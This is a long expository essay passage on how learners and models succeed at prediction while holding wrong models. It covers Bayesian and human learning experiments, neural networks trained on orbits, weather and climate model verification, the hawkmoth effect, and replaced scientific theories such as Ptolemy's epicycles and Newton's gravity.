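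η has to be chosen without knowing the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, tries a range of values and, for each one, predicts every data point from the points before it. It scores these predictions by the average loss of single models drawn from the posterior. No single model can make narrow predictions at the origin and wide ones elsewhere, so a mixture doesn't improve its score by combining models that fan out away from the origin. Scoring the averaged prediction instead would reward the mixture in the table, and in their experiments it gave an η close to 1 and no improvement.

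With SafeBayes, the program needed about twice as many points to reach a given accuracy as it did when the noise was equal, which is roughly what one would expect when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes generally did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause trouble, and say that whether real data behave this way needs further study. The effect shrank when they let the easy points scatter a little around the origin, and one widely used prior avoided the problem until they raised the share of easy points. Anyone who cares only about log-loss has no reason to learn more slowly, because ordinary Bayes did very well on that measure. But the experiment undermines the hope that a Bayesian with a good model on the list will soon predict about as well as that model on measures other than log-loss.

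### People who start with a wrong model

People don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so they might notice a problem that the program missed. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) tested whether people correct a wrong model when they get plenty of evidence against it. Unlike the monopolist's sales figures, this evidence didn't depend on what the learner did.

In one experiment, 64 students were told that 15 of 100 projects were successes and that a test gave the right verdict on a project 80 per cent of the time. They were asked how likely a randomly chosen project was to be a success if it tested positive. On average, the test correctly flags 12 of the 15 successes and wrongly flags 17 of the 85 failures, so the answer is 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent. Most of the students said 80 per cent, a mistake that psychologists call base-rate neglect because it ignores how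 rare successes are. Fewer than 5 per cent answered correctly.

The students then did the task for 200 rounds. In each round they learned the test result and whether the project had succeeded, and the screen kept a record of every past round. On average, a student saw about 59 positive tests. About 24 of those projects would have succeeded, compared with the 47 that a belief of 80 per cent implies.

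A second group of 64 students did the same task without being told how many projects were successes or how reliable the test was, but they ended up closer to the truth. Esponda and colleagues ran versions of the experiment with other students to find out why.

| Average belief after 200 rounds (correct answer: 41%) | Given the figures | Not given the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 54% | 46% |
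| Told after round 1 if their answer was wrong | 43% | – |
| Shown a running table of success rates | 44% | 41% |

Students who had been given the figures still thought, on average, that a project with a positive test was more likely to succeed than to fail. The gap between the groups disappeared when Esponda and colleagues left out the students who had started with base-rate neglect. Those students could learn, since telling them once that their answer was wrong removed most of the error.

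Confidence in the wrong model also reduced how much evidence people looked at. In another version, students could at any time lock in an answer for all the remaining rounds. Only half of those given the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds of feedback, compared with 94 per cent of those who weren't.

Esponda and colleagues fitted a simple learning model to separate the effects of excess confidence and inattention. In this model, the students given the figures were only as confident in their first answer as if they had already seen about four positive tests. Someone that confident who started from the students' average first answer of 64 per cent and made full use of 59 positive tests would have ended up at about 43 per cent. The students' actual average was 54 per cent, which suggests that they ignored most of the feedback. Esponda and colleagues conclude that the two effects were about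 equally responsible for the gap between the groups.

Having the figures from the start did help students when the researchers changed the success rate and the test's reliability and told both groups the new values. Some of these students had evidently learned why their first answer was wrong, while the other group had mostly learned a frequency that no longer applied.

The participants were students working for a $25 prize, and scientists have stronger reasons to examine their data. But the experiment suggests that Box's advice to study what a model fails to explain is harder to follow than it sounds. The students had a correct description of the problem and a record that contradicted their answer, but many of them lacked a reason to check the record.

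### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Neural networks allow a different test because they start training without a prior theory. The test is whether a network that learns to predict something almost perfectly has also learned the rule behind it.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that the planet would stay still.

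They then trained the network a little further to report the gravitational force on a planet. A network that already relied on Newton's law should need few examples for this, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

The network's answers were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described them, and ran it on five random samples. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three didn't contain the distance. Another network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, also failed.

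The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the answers of a simple comparison method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. So the test can be passed, but the comparison method had a large advantage, since the network had to work out the masses and velocities from a list of positions.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what networks may learn instead. Networks trained on game records chose legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to do the task they were trained on. As Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, their method can test whether a network uses a particular rule, but it can't identify the rule the network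 does use.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. The network began with no information about which bins were next to each other and never fully learned this, so it couldn't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

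Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to them during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. This produced accurate predictions, but still not Newton's law. They then varied how many past positions the network could use and tested which quantities a linear formula could recover from its internal activity. In the table, a score of 1 means that the formula recovers the quantity perfectly.

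| Past positions available | Score for the force | Score for the ellipse's shape | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

With 100 positions, the network worked like the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described each orbit as an ellipse. It fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and continued along it. With only two positions it couldn't do that, because many ellipses pass through two points. It had to use something like Newton's method:

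next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. For example, suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. If the planet is crossing the horizontal axis at x = 1, straight-line motion would take it to x = 1.020 one step later. It goes to 0.980 instead, and the difference of 0.040 is the acceleration times 0.2².

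The network that relied on ellipses predicted better than the one that relied on forces. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The ellipse is also an accurate description of these data, because a single planet orbiting a fixed sun follows one exactly, so nothing in the training data could have contradicted it. The pull of a second large planet would distort the ellipse, but the law of force would still hold. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would perform better in unfamiliar situations.

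Their reply therefore supports part of what Vafa and colleagues concluded. A general-purpose network can find Newton's forces, but the researchers' choice of data led it there, not accurate prediction. They withheld the data that made ellipses work, and they knew to do so because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions. They also tested for forces by reading the network's internal activity, which shows that the information is present but not that the network could write down the law.

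Success at a practical task is even weaker evidence that a network has found the right rule. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a cart that has to swing a pole upright. Each system has an internal model that predicts what will happen next. When the systems learned from images, some did their task well even though these predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. When one of these systems had to plan using only its internal model, without the other parts it had learned for the task, its performance on the pole and on a similar pendulum fell sharply, because those parts had been compensating for the model's errors. For a version trained on 30 tasks, the accuracy of the internal predictions had no significant correlation with task performance.

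### Networks that agree with one another

Many networks trained separately, on different data and for different purposes, develop similar internal representations, which are the lists of numbers they compute from inputs such as pictures or sentences. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", and that larger networks and more varied data and tasks drive the convergence. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and a large enough network would model what casts them. Huh and colleagues connect this to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

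Researchers can measure how similar two networks are without interpreting the numbers inside them. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to networks that predict the effects of actions. It mainly checks whether two networks place the same items close together. Suppose a researcher gives two networks the same 1,000 items and lists each item's 10 nearest neighbours in each network. If the networks were unrelated, the lists would overlap by about 1 per cent. A much larger overlap would show that the networks group the items in similar ways.

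The hypothesis claims both that networks converge and that what they converge on reflects the reality behind the data. Neighbour lists can support only the first claim, because they compare networks with each other. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the inference to an underlying reality "unmotivated". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the alignment may come from chance or spurious correlations. It also offers a more modest reading, in which networks converge on the structure that generates their observations.

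Even on the modest reading, a network can learn something false about the world. If people mostly photograph and write about beaches on sunny days, a network trained on the photographs and another trained on the text will both represent beaches as nearly always sunny. More data of the same kind will only strengthen this agreement, because both datasets overrepresent sunny days.

The training method can also produce agreement. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes the proposal that the usual way of training deep networks tends to produce simple representations. Simple representations often predict new data well, but, as in the staircase models, the simplest good predictor can be very different from the truth. If networks agree because they share this tendency towards simplicity, their agreement comes partly from how they were trained.

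*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes comparing networks with human brains, which are not trained by the same method. If brains and networks both approach a correct picture of reality, larger and more capable networks should resemble brain activity more closely. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so a model could resemble a brain because it has picked up human ways of describing the world, including mistaken ones.

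Esponda and colleagues' experiment shows that people can agree because they share a mistake. Of the 64 students who were given the figures, 36 began with the same pair of wrong answers, 80 per cent for a positive test and 20 per cent for a negative one, because they had ignored the base rate. Anyone who relied only on agreement among the students would have accepted those answers as correct.

### What an invented truth can't test

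An experiment with a made-up rule can refute a general claim with a single example. Grünwald and van Ommen showed with one set of data that having a good model among the candidates doesn't guarantee good predictions at realistic sample sizes. Experimenters can also change one thing at a time. Esponda and colleagues could attribute the students' beliefs to the figures because everything else about the task was the same for both groups. Historians, by contrast, can't rerun seventeenth-century astronomy without Kepler's ellipses to see whether Newton would still have found his law.

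These experiments can't show how often the same failures happen in real research, because the designers chose the rule, the data and usually the learner's mistake. Their learners also had fewer options than scientists do. The program couldn't add a model with unequal noise, and the orbit-predicting network couldn't obtain observations of two large planets passing close to each other. Most importantly, the designers knew what to look for. Liu and colleagues found forces and ellipses inside their networks because physicists had already described both. If a network had represented orbits in a third way that nobody has thought of, the same tests could have missed it.

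## The record of weather and climate models

Nobody knows the exact rule that the atmosphere follows, but meteorologists can check their forecasts within days. They can do this every day all over the world, which Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, call a fundamental advantage over many other sciences. Forecasts have improved for decades even though the models are certainly wrong. A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid, and modellers replace anything too small for the grid, such as a single cloud, with a formula for its average effect.

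### How forecasters keep score

The best-known score uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 kilometres up. Forecasters subtract the usual height for the place and season from both the forecast height and the actual height, then correlate the two sets of differences. Bauer and colleagues say that a correlation above 60 per cent indicates a useful forecast and one above 80 per cent a very accurate one.

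A little algebra shows why 60 per cent is a sensible threshold. If the forecast departures and the real ones both average zero and have variance s², and their correlation is r, the mean squared error is

2s²(1 − r).

A forecaster who always predicts the usual height has an error of s², the same as a forecast with a correlation of 50 per cent. At a correlation of 60 per cent the error falls to 0.8s², and at 80 per cent to 0.4s².

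The forecaster can reduce the squared error further by multiplying every predicted departure by the correlation, r. When r is 60 per cent, this lowers the error from 0.8s² to 0.64s². The correlation doesn't change, but every storm in the forecast is now too weak. Forecasters track many scores because a model can improve on one and get worse on another.

Forecasters compare their predictions with an analysis, an estimate of the state of the atmosphere that is itself partly a product of a model because it combines observations with a short-range forecast. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) describes how the choice of reference affects rankings of the world's forecasting centres. When each centre checks its tropical wind forecasts against its own analysis, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) doesn't lead at low altitude two days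 ahead, but it has the smallest overall error when they all check against observations.

### A day per decade

Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts for 3 to 10 days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier.

This gain came from better starting data as well as better equations. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere caught up with those for the northern hemisphere after 1999, when forecasters learned to make fuller use of satellite data. Bauer and colleagues also describe a six-day forecast for February 2014 that went badly wrong over Europe. ECMWF traced the error to the tropical east Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When researchers reran the forecast and kept that area close to the analysis, about half the error over Europe disappeared.

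ECMWF measures the progress of its forecasting system by comparing its forecasts with others made from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that uses a fixed version of its model. An unusually predictable year improves both sets of forecasts, so it has less effect on the gap between them. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that, by this comparison, 2025 brought the largest improvement in over a decade, after an upgrade in November 2024. The upgrade changed both the model and the way it takes in observations, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changes to the equations.

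Haiden and colleagues report that the share of temperature forecasts with large errors has fallen from about 7 per cent to 3 per cent in twenty years. The average error in forecasts of a tropical cyclone's position three days ahead has reached a record low of just under 150 kilometres. However, the 500-hectopascal correlation did not clearly improve in the latest year.

### Forecasts without equations of motion

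Since 2025, ECMWF has also issued forecasts from a neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Networks of this kind contain no explicit equations for wind, heat or moisture. Developers train them on about 40 years of reconstructed weather to predict the atmosphere's state, typically 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast ten days ahead in 6-hour steps, the network runs 40 times, with each run after the first starting from the previous prediction.

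Haiden and colleagues found that the learned models were about a third of a day ahead of ECMWF's physical model in forecasting large-scale weather. By 2026, ECMWF had found that AIFS's errors were 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physical model's for most variables up to 15 days ahead, and that its lead in forecasting rain was up to a day. When ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026, it reported that AIFS also did better at forecasting waves and snow cover.

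The learned models do worse on intensity, partly because of how developers train them. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 40 metres per second to one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. If a forecaster picks one town, the squared error summed over both towns is zero half the time and 3,200 the other half, for an average of 1,600. Forecasting 20 metres per second for both towns gives an error of 800, even though they can never both get that wind. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to forecast the average.

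In ECMWF's two-day forecasts for Storm Éowyn in January 2025, the learned model AIFS placed the strongest wind more accurately than the physical model did, but gave it a speed of 33 metres per second instead of 46. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) adds that learned models can do worse than physical ones on record-breaking extremes, which their training data don't contain.

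Beucler and colleagues also stress that the learned models still depend on the physical ones. Physical models help produce the reconstructed weather used for training, the starting data for each forecast and the analyses used for scoring. If physical modelling got worse, the learned forecasts would too.

### When a more realistic model predicts worse

Learned models can forecast well while getting some basic features of the atmosphere wrong. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to run the weather backwards. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information, and tiny errors grow very quickly when physicists run the equations backwards. But a network trained on ERA5 gave useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

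The networks also lacked the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances grow much faster than large ones and spread to larger scales. To find out why, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a set of equations with 8 slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at every tenth time step, forecast them well, could run backwards and had no butterfly effect. Networks given all the variables at every time step behaved much more like the equations. Their backward runs blew up and small disturbances grew quickly, but their error in forecasting the slow variables was about seven times larger.

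The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, a learned model that comes in versions with different time steps. The 1-hour version had more realistic error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small-scale weather without reproducing its fast-growing errors. The 1-hour version's forecasts may also fail sooner because it has to run 24 times as often, which lets more of its own errors build up.

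This resembles the orbit experiments, in which a network that fitted ellipses predicted better than one that used forces. A drop in a model's forecast error therefore doesn't show that it describes the atmosphere better in other respects. The networks' omissions may matter more when conditions change, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that they may help explain the networks' trouble with unprecedented extremes.

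### How far ahead anyone can forecast

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report that errors in an early model doubled every five days. But a constant doubling time doesn't create a fixed limit. If errors always doubled in five days, each tenfold reduction in the starting error would extend the forecast range by nearly 17 days.

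The butterfly effect would limit how far ahead the weather can be forecast, because errors at smaller scales grow faster. Suppose an error takes 8 days to spread from large weather systems to the whole globe, 4 days to reach large systems from systems half their size, 2 days for the step before that, and so on. The total, 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …, never exceeds 16 days, however small the error is at the start.

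The limit is slightly higher in more realistic physical models. Vonich and Hakim cite experiments that compare a detailed model with a slightly disturbed copy. The differences between the two stopped growing after about 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

Researchers tried to beat the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted, using GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast, compared it with what happened, adjusted the starting data to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. For 732 forecasts from 2020, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, tuned over a longer period, the 500-hectopascal correlation stayed above 60 per cent for 27.5 days.

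Nobody could have issued Vonich and Hakim's GraphCast forecasts in advance, because tuning the starting data requires knowing the weather being forecast. The tuning also partly corrects GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned data to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, and the benefit peaked at four days. If GraphCast lacks the butterfly effect, as other learned models do, its forecasts can't show that the effect places no limit on predicting the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim showed that GraphCast can follow the large-scale weather for about four weeks from some starting data, but it is not known whether forecasters could find such data in time.

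### Climate models

A climate projection is an estimate of how averages and extremes will change if, for example, greenhouse gases increase, not a forecast of whether it will rain on a particular day in 2070. Beucler and colleagues point out that modellers have no observations of many of the conditions they ask about, so it seems impossible to learn the answers from past weather alone.

Successive generations of climate models have reproduced today's climate more closely. But their estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled are still spread at least as widely as the range that scientists gave in 1979. (Scientists have narrowed their overall estimate, but by using other evidence as well, such as past climates and the warming observed so far.)

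A simple calculation shows how models can agree about the present and disagree about this warming. Suppose that doubling carbon dioxide traps an extra 4 watts per square metre, and that each degree of warming makes the planet lose λ watts more. The planet stops warming when the two balance, so

warming = 4/λ.

The planet warms by 2 °C if λ is 2 and by 4 °C if λ is 1. Models differ in λ partly because their clouds respond differently to warming. Two models could have the same clouds today, and so fit today's climate equally well, but if the clouds thin out more in one of them as the planet warms, that model will predict more warming. Reducing the models' errors in simulating today's climate therefore doesn't necessarily bring their predictions closer together.

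Old projections provide a more direct test. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. According to Skeptical Science, which explains climate research to the public, 10 of the 17 projections matched the observations, 4 showed too much warming and 3 too little.

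Some projections missed because they assumed the wrong greenhouse gas emissions, rather than because the model's physics was wrong. Suppose a model warms by 0.5 °C for every extra watt per square metre, and its users assume an increase of 2 watts, so they project 1 °C of warming. If the increase turns out to be 1.5 watts and the planet warms by 0.75 °C, the projection was too warm even though the model's response was right. With the same assumed increase, a model that warms by only 0.375 °C per watt would have projected the correct warming because its two errors cancelled.

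Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per watt, and found that 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. This is good evidence that the models captured the main causes of global warming. It is stronger evidence than a fit to past temperatures, because the modellers couldn't adjust their models to data that didn't yet exist. But the comparison tests only the global average, and scientists don't know the real increase in watts exactly.

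A climate model can get the global average temperature right and the regional pattern wrong. Most models simulate warming in the eastern tropical Pacific since about 1980, while observations show little warming there or slight cooling. Ocean temperatures in that region affect rainfall across much of the world, so a planner who needs to know about future droughts can't rely on a model's record of predicting the global average.

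### Why agreement among climate models is weak evidence

Climate scientists often average the results of many models and treat the spread between them as a guide to the uncertainty. This would work well if the models' errors were independent, but research centres borrow code from one another and use similar formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes.

Suppose 30 models each have a typical error of 1 °C, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

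ρ + (1 − ρ)/30.

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the average has a typical error of 0.18 °C. If ρ is 0.5, the typical error is 0.72 °C, about the same as for the average of two independent models. Adding more models of the same kind would never bring it below 0.71 °C.

The spread of the results doesn't reveal this problem, because it reflects only the errors that the models don't share. With ρ at 0.5, the 30 results would typically lie about 0.7 °C from their average. Someone who assumed they were independent would calculate a typical error of 0.13 °C for the average, but the actual typical error would be more than five times as large.

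Learned weather models can share errors through their training data. Beucler and colleagues compared forecasts of Typhoon Saola in 2023 from two learned models, Pangu-Weather and GenCast. The networks have quite different designs, but both represented the storm's intensity poorly. Beucler and colleagues connect this with ERA5, the usual source of training data, which also represents the intensity of tropical cyclones poorly.

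### A small error in the equations

Some philosophers and statisticians argue that nonlinear models have a more basic problem than shared errors. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) claims that even the slightest error in a nonlinear model's equations undermines its ability to give probabilities that people can act on.

Their example is a pond of fish. Let x be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A modeller believes that the next week's value is

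y = 4x(1 − x),

a well-known equation called the logistic map. Frigg and colleagues write the true rule as a longer formula with powers of x up to the fourth, but for the case they study it simplifies to

next value = y − 0.02y(1 − y).

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week. If both start from exactly 0.3, they give these values:

| Week | Model | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
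| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

By week 10, the model predicts an almost empty pond when it is actually a third full, even though the starting value was perfect.

Chaotic systems also magnify errors in the starting data, but forecasters can deal with those by running a model from many slightly different starting points and reporting how often each outcome occurs. This set of runs is called an ensemble. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting points through both rules. The true rule's ensemble gave sensible probabilities. The wrong model's ensemble looked similar to it after four weeks, but the two barely overlapped after eight, when the model gave high probabilities to outcomes that didn't happen and low probabilities to those that did. When they repeated this with 2,048 random starting distributions, the model's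 eight-week probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of cases.

Even the four-week probabilities were dangerous to bet on. Frigg and colleagues imagined that the modeller opened a casino and took bets on the number of fish four weeks ahead, with odds based on the model. Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each. They knew nothing the casino didn't, and each bet a tenth of their money on outcomes within a certain range of odds. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had at least £10,000 and the other two were broke.

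The casino loses because it can lose far more by underestimating a probability than it can win by overestimating one. If it gives an outcome a probability of 1 in 1,000, it pays £1,000 for every £1 bet. If the outcome really happens 1 time in 100, each £1 bet returns £10 to the bettor on average. When the casino overestimates a probability, it can't win more than the stakes.

Frigg and colleagues call this sensitivity to errors in the equations the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. They argue that it is probably widespread, because mathematicians have found that many systems lack structural stability, the property that any sufficiently small change in a system's equations leaves its behaviour almost unchanged. They conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction must first show that it is structurally stable. *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models* examines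 a real case, UKCP09, the climate projections that the British government produced to help planners in areas such as transport, water supply and coastal defence.

### Replies

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, object that a lack of structural stability implies much less than this. A system loses the guarantee if a single closely neighbouring rule behaves even slightly differently. We can't infer from that loss how large the errors will be, how soon they will appear or how many neighbouring rules produce them. They point out that astronomers predict the solar system's motions very well even though it isn't structurally stable.

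They also argue that the fish example is contrived. A mathematician can add a small amount of any other formula to any rule and keep the one-step error below 0.005. Some of the resulting rules will behave wildly and others won't, so a single wild one doesn't show that scientists are likely to make that kind of error.

This objection is less convincing. The logistic map doubles small errors each week on average, so an error of 0.005, whatever its cause, can grow to the size of the whole range in about eight weeks. A much more ordinary mistake has the same effect. For example, if the true rule is 3.98x(1 − x), the one-week error is again at most 0.005, but starting from 0.3, the true value in week 10 is 0.59 and the model predicts 0.04. The example is unusual mainly because its errors double quickly compared with the time between observations.

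Researchers have to find out case by case whether this happens in real models, as Nabergall and colleagues say. They report that small changes to weather and climate models usually make little difference, with some exceptions. A week or more before Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, ECMWF's model correctly predicted that it would come ashore, while the main American model predicted that it would head out to sea.

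Weather forecasters can also check their probabilities against what happens. If the casino owner had done this, the owner would have noticed the losses within a few rounds. ECMWF randomly varies uncertain parts of its model as well as the starting data, so that the ensemble allows for some errors in the equations. It then checks whether the spread of the forecasts matches their errors. Haiden and colleagues found a very good match for 500-hectopascal heights, though the spread was too small for temperatures about 1.5 kilometres up.

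Climate modellers can't check a projection for 2100 in this way, but they are also asking a different kind of question. The difference matters because climate science is the argument's presumptive target, according to *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (Winsberg and Goodwin, 2016). The fish model fails to predict the population in week 8 from the current population. A climate projection is more like an estimate of how often the pond will be nearly empty over many years, which hardly depends on the starting population. Frigg and colleagues found that the probabilities from their two rules became similar again after 16 and 32 weeks.

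They warn that this won't happen in every system, because two similar rules can have different long-run statistics. Climate models' estimates of warming from doubled carbon dioxide differ in this way. Nabergall and colleagues agree that even the best climate models can't yet support some projections that policymakers need, especially regional ones. But they attribute this to poorly understood processes and coarse grids, which scientists can study and improve one at a time, rather than to a general property of nonlinear equations.

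## The record of replaced scientific theories

Weather forecasters have improved their models for decades while keeping the same basic physics. Over longer periods, scientists have also replaced basic physics, giving up theories that predicted well but relied on things we now think don't exist, such as a fluid that carries heat. Philosophers disagree about whether this record shows that science is approaching the truth or replacing one useful but false theory with another.

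### Success as evidence of truth

Scientific realism is the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe directly. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for it in 1975, when he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If atoms did not exist, it would be an astonishing coincidence that chemists who assume they exist get so much right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, the strong realism of the 1970s included the claim that science converges on a true account of the world.

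Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied with a list of twelve theories that succeeded for a time but were about things we no longer believe in. It includes the crystalline spheres that carried the planets, the phlogiston that burning wood gave off, and caloric, the fluid of heat. Laudan argued that such theories can't be approximately true, just as a theory of genes couldn't be if there were nothing like genes. He guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose entities we still accept, there were half a dozen whose entities we reject. The pessimistic induction is the inference from this record that today's theories will probably fail too.

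The ether is the hardest case for realists. Augustin Fresnel described light as waves in an ether, a substance that filled all space. In 1818 Siméon Denis Poisson, who doubted the theory, showed that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Nobody had adjusted Fresnel's theory to fit this result. Some of Laudan's other cases are weaker, since it is hard to name a surprising prediction that the theory of the four bodily humours got right. Realists can exclude these weaker cases by counting only theories that made successful predictions of this kind, but they can't exclude the ether that way.

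Laudan also pointed to theories that failed even though they were right about what exists. Alfred Wegener said that the continents move, but most geologists rejected the idea for decades. Atomic theory explained so little in the eighteenth century that most chemists abandoned it.

Putnam's argument has a gap even without these cases. The philosopher Colin Howson argued that it ignores the base rate, which is the proportion of candidate theories that are true. Suppose that one in 1,000 candidates is approximately true, that all the true ones succeed, and that 5 per cent of the false ones do too. Then about 50 false theories succeed for every true one, and a successful theory has only a 2 per cent chance of being true. If half of all candidates were true, the chance would be 95 per cent. Stathis Psillos replied that base rates can sometimes be ignored, but *On No Miracles and the Base Rate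 Fallacy* finds this defence inadequate. Nobody knows the actual base rate, which is one reason both sides turn to history.

### Circles upon circles

In Ptolemy's astronomy, a planet moves round a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger circle. People used tables based on this theory for centuries in navigation, medicine and astrology, according to eCampusOntario's *Scientific Progress*.

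The philosopher N. R. Hanson showed in 1960 how powerful the method is. With enough circles, an astronomer can reproduce any closed path that a planet repeats, as closely as anyone likes. If a complex number z stands for the planet's position on a plane, the path is

z(t) = c₀ + c₁e^(iωt) + c₂e^(2iωt) + c₋₁e^(−iωt) + …

Each term after the first is a circle whose radius is the size of c. The planet goes round it a whole number of times per orbit, forwards or backwards. This is the same mathematics as building a signal from sine waves.

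Mars's orbit around the Sun is very nearly an ellipse. The table shows how closely circles can approximate that ellipse, with the planet moving at the correct varying speed.

| Circles used | Largest error in position, as a share of Mars's average distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 0.47% |
| 3 | 0.14% |
| 4 | 0.03% |

An astronomer could keep reducing the errors in a model of a planet's motion by adding more circles, but would never learn from them that the Sun's gravity causes the motion. With different radii, the same method would fit a planet that travelled round a square, so a good fit is not evidence about the cause.

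Ptolemy mostly used one epicycle per planet, and historians have found little sign that later astronomers added dozens. He built his models to predict directions in the sky, and they were much less accurate about distances. In his model, the Moon comes almost twice as close to the Earth at some times as at others, so it should sometimes look nearly twice as wide, but its apparent width varies by only about 14 per cent. Ptolemy also placed Venus between the Earth and the Sun, where it could never look nearly full, but in 1610 Galileo saw it nearly full through a telescope.

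### Mercury and the missing force

Newton's theory of gravity did include a cause, and its successes were more impressive. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated that an unseen planet pulling on Uranus must be.

Le Verrier then found a similar problem with Mercury. The long axis of its orbit slowly turns, by about 575 arcseconds per century against the stars (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532, which leaves 43. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but this time there wasn't one. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the difference with general relativity, which adds to each orbit a turn of

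6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)].

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit, and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds per century.

Mercury travels about 538 million arcseconds round the Sun in a century, so Newton's error of 43 arcseconds was about one part in 12 million. Yet *Approximate Truth and Descriptive Nesting* (Barrett, 2008) points out that the two theories explain the orbit in contradictory ways. In Newton's theory, the planet's path curves because gravity pulls on it, whereas in Einstein's, no force acts on the planet, which follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime.

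The numerical error in Newton's theory isn't always tiny. In his theory, the path of a particle moving at the speed of light would bend by 0.87 arcseconds as it grazed the Sun, about half the 1.75 arcseconds given by Einstein's theory. Newton's theory is a good approximation only when gravity is weak and things move slowly.

### How an old theory fits inside its successor

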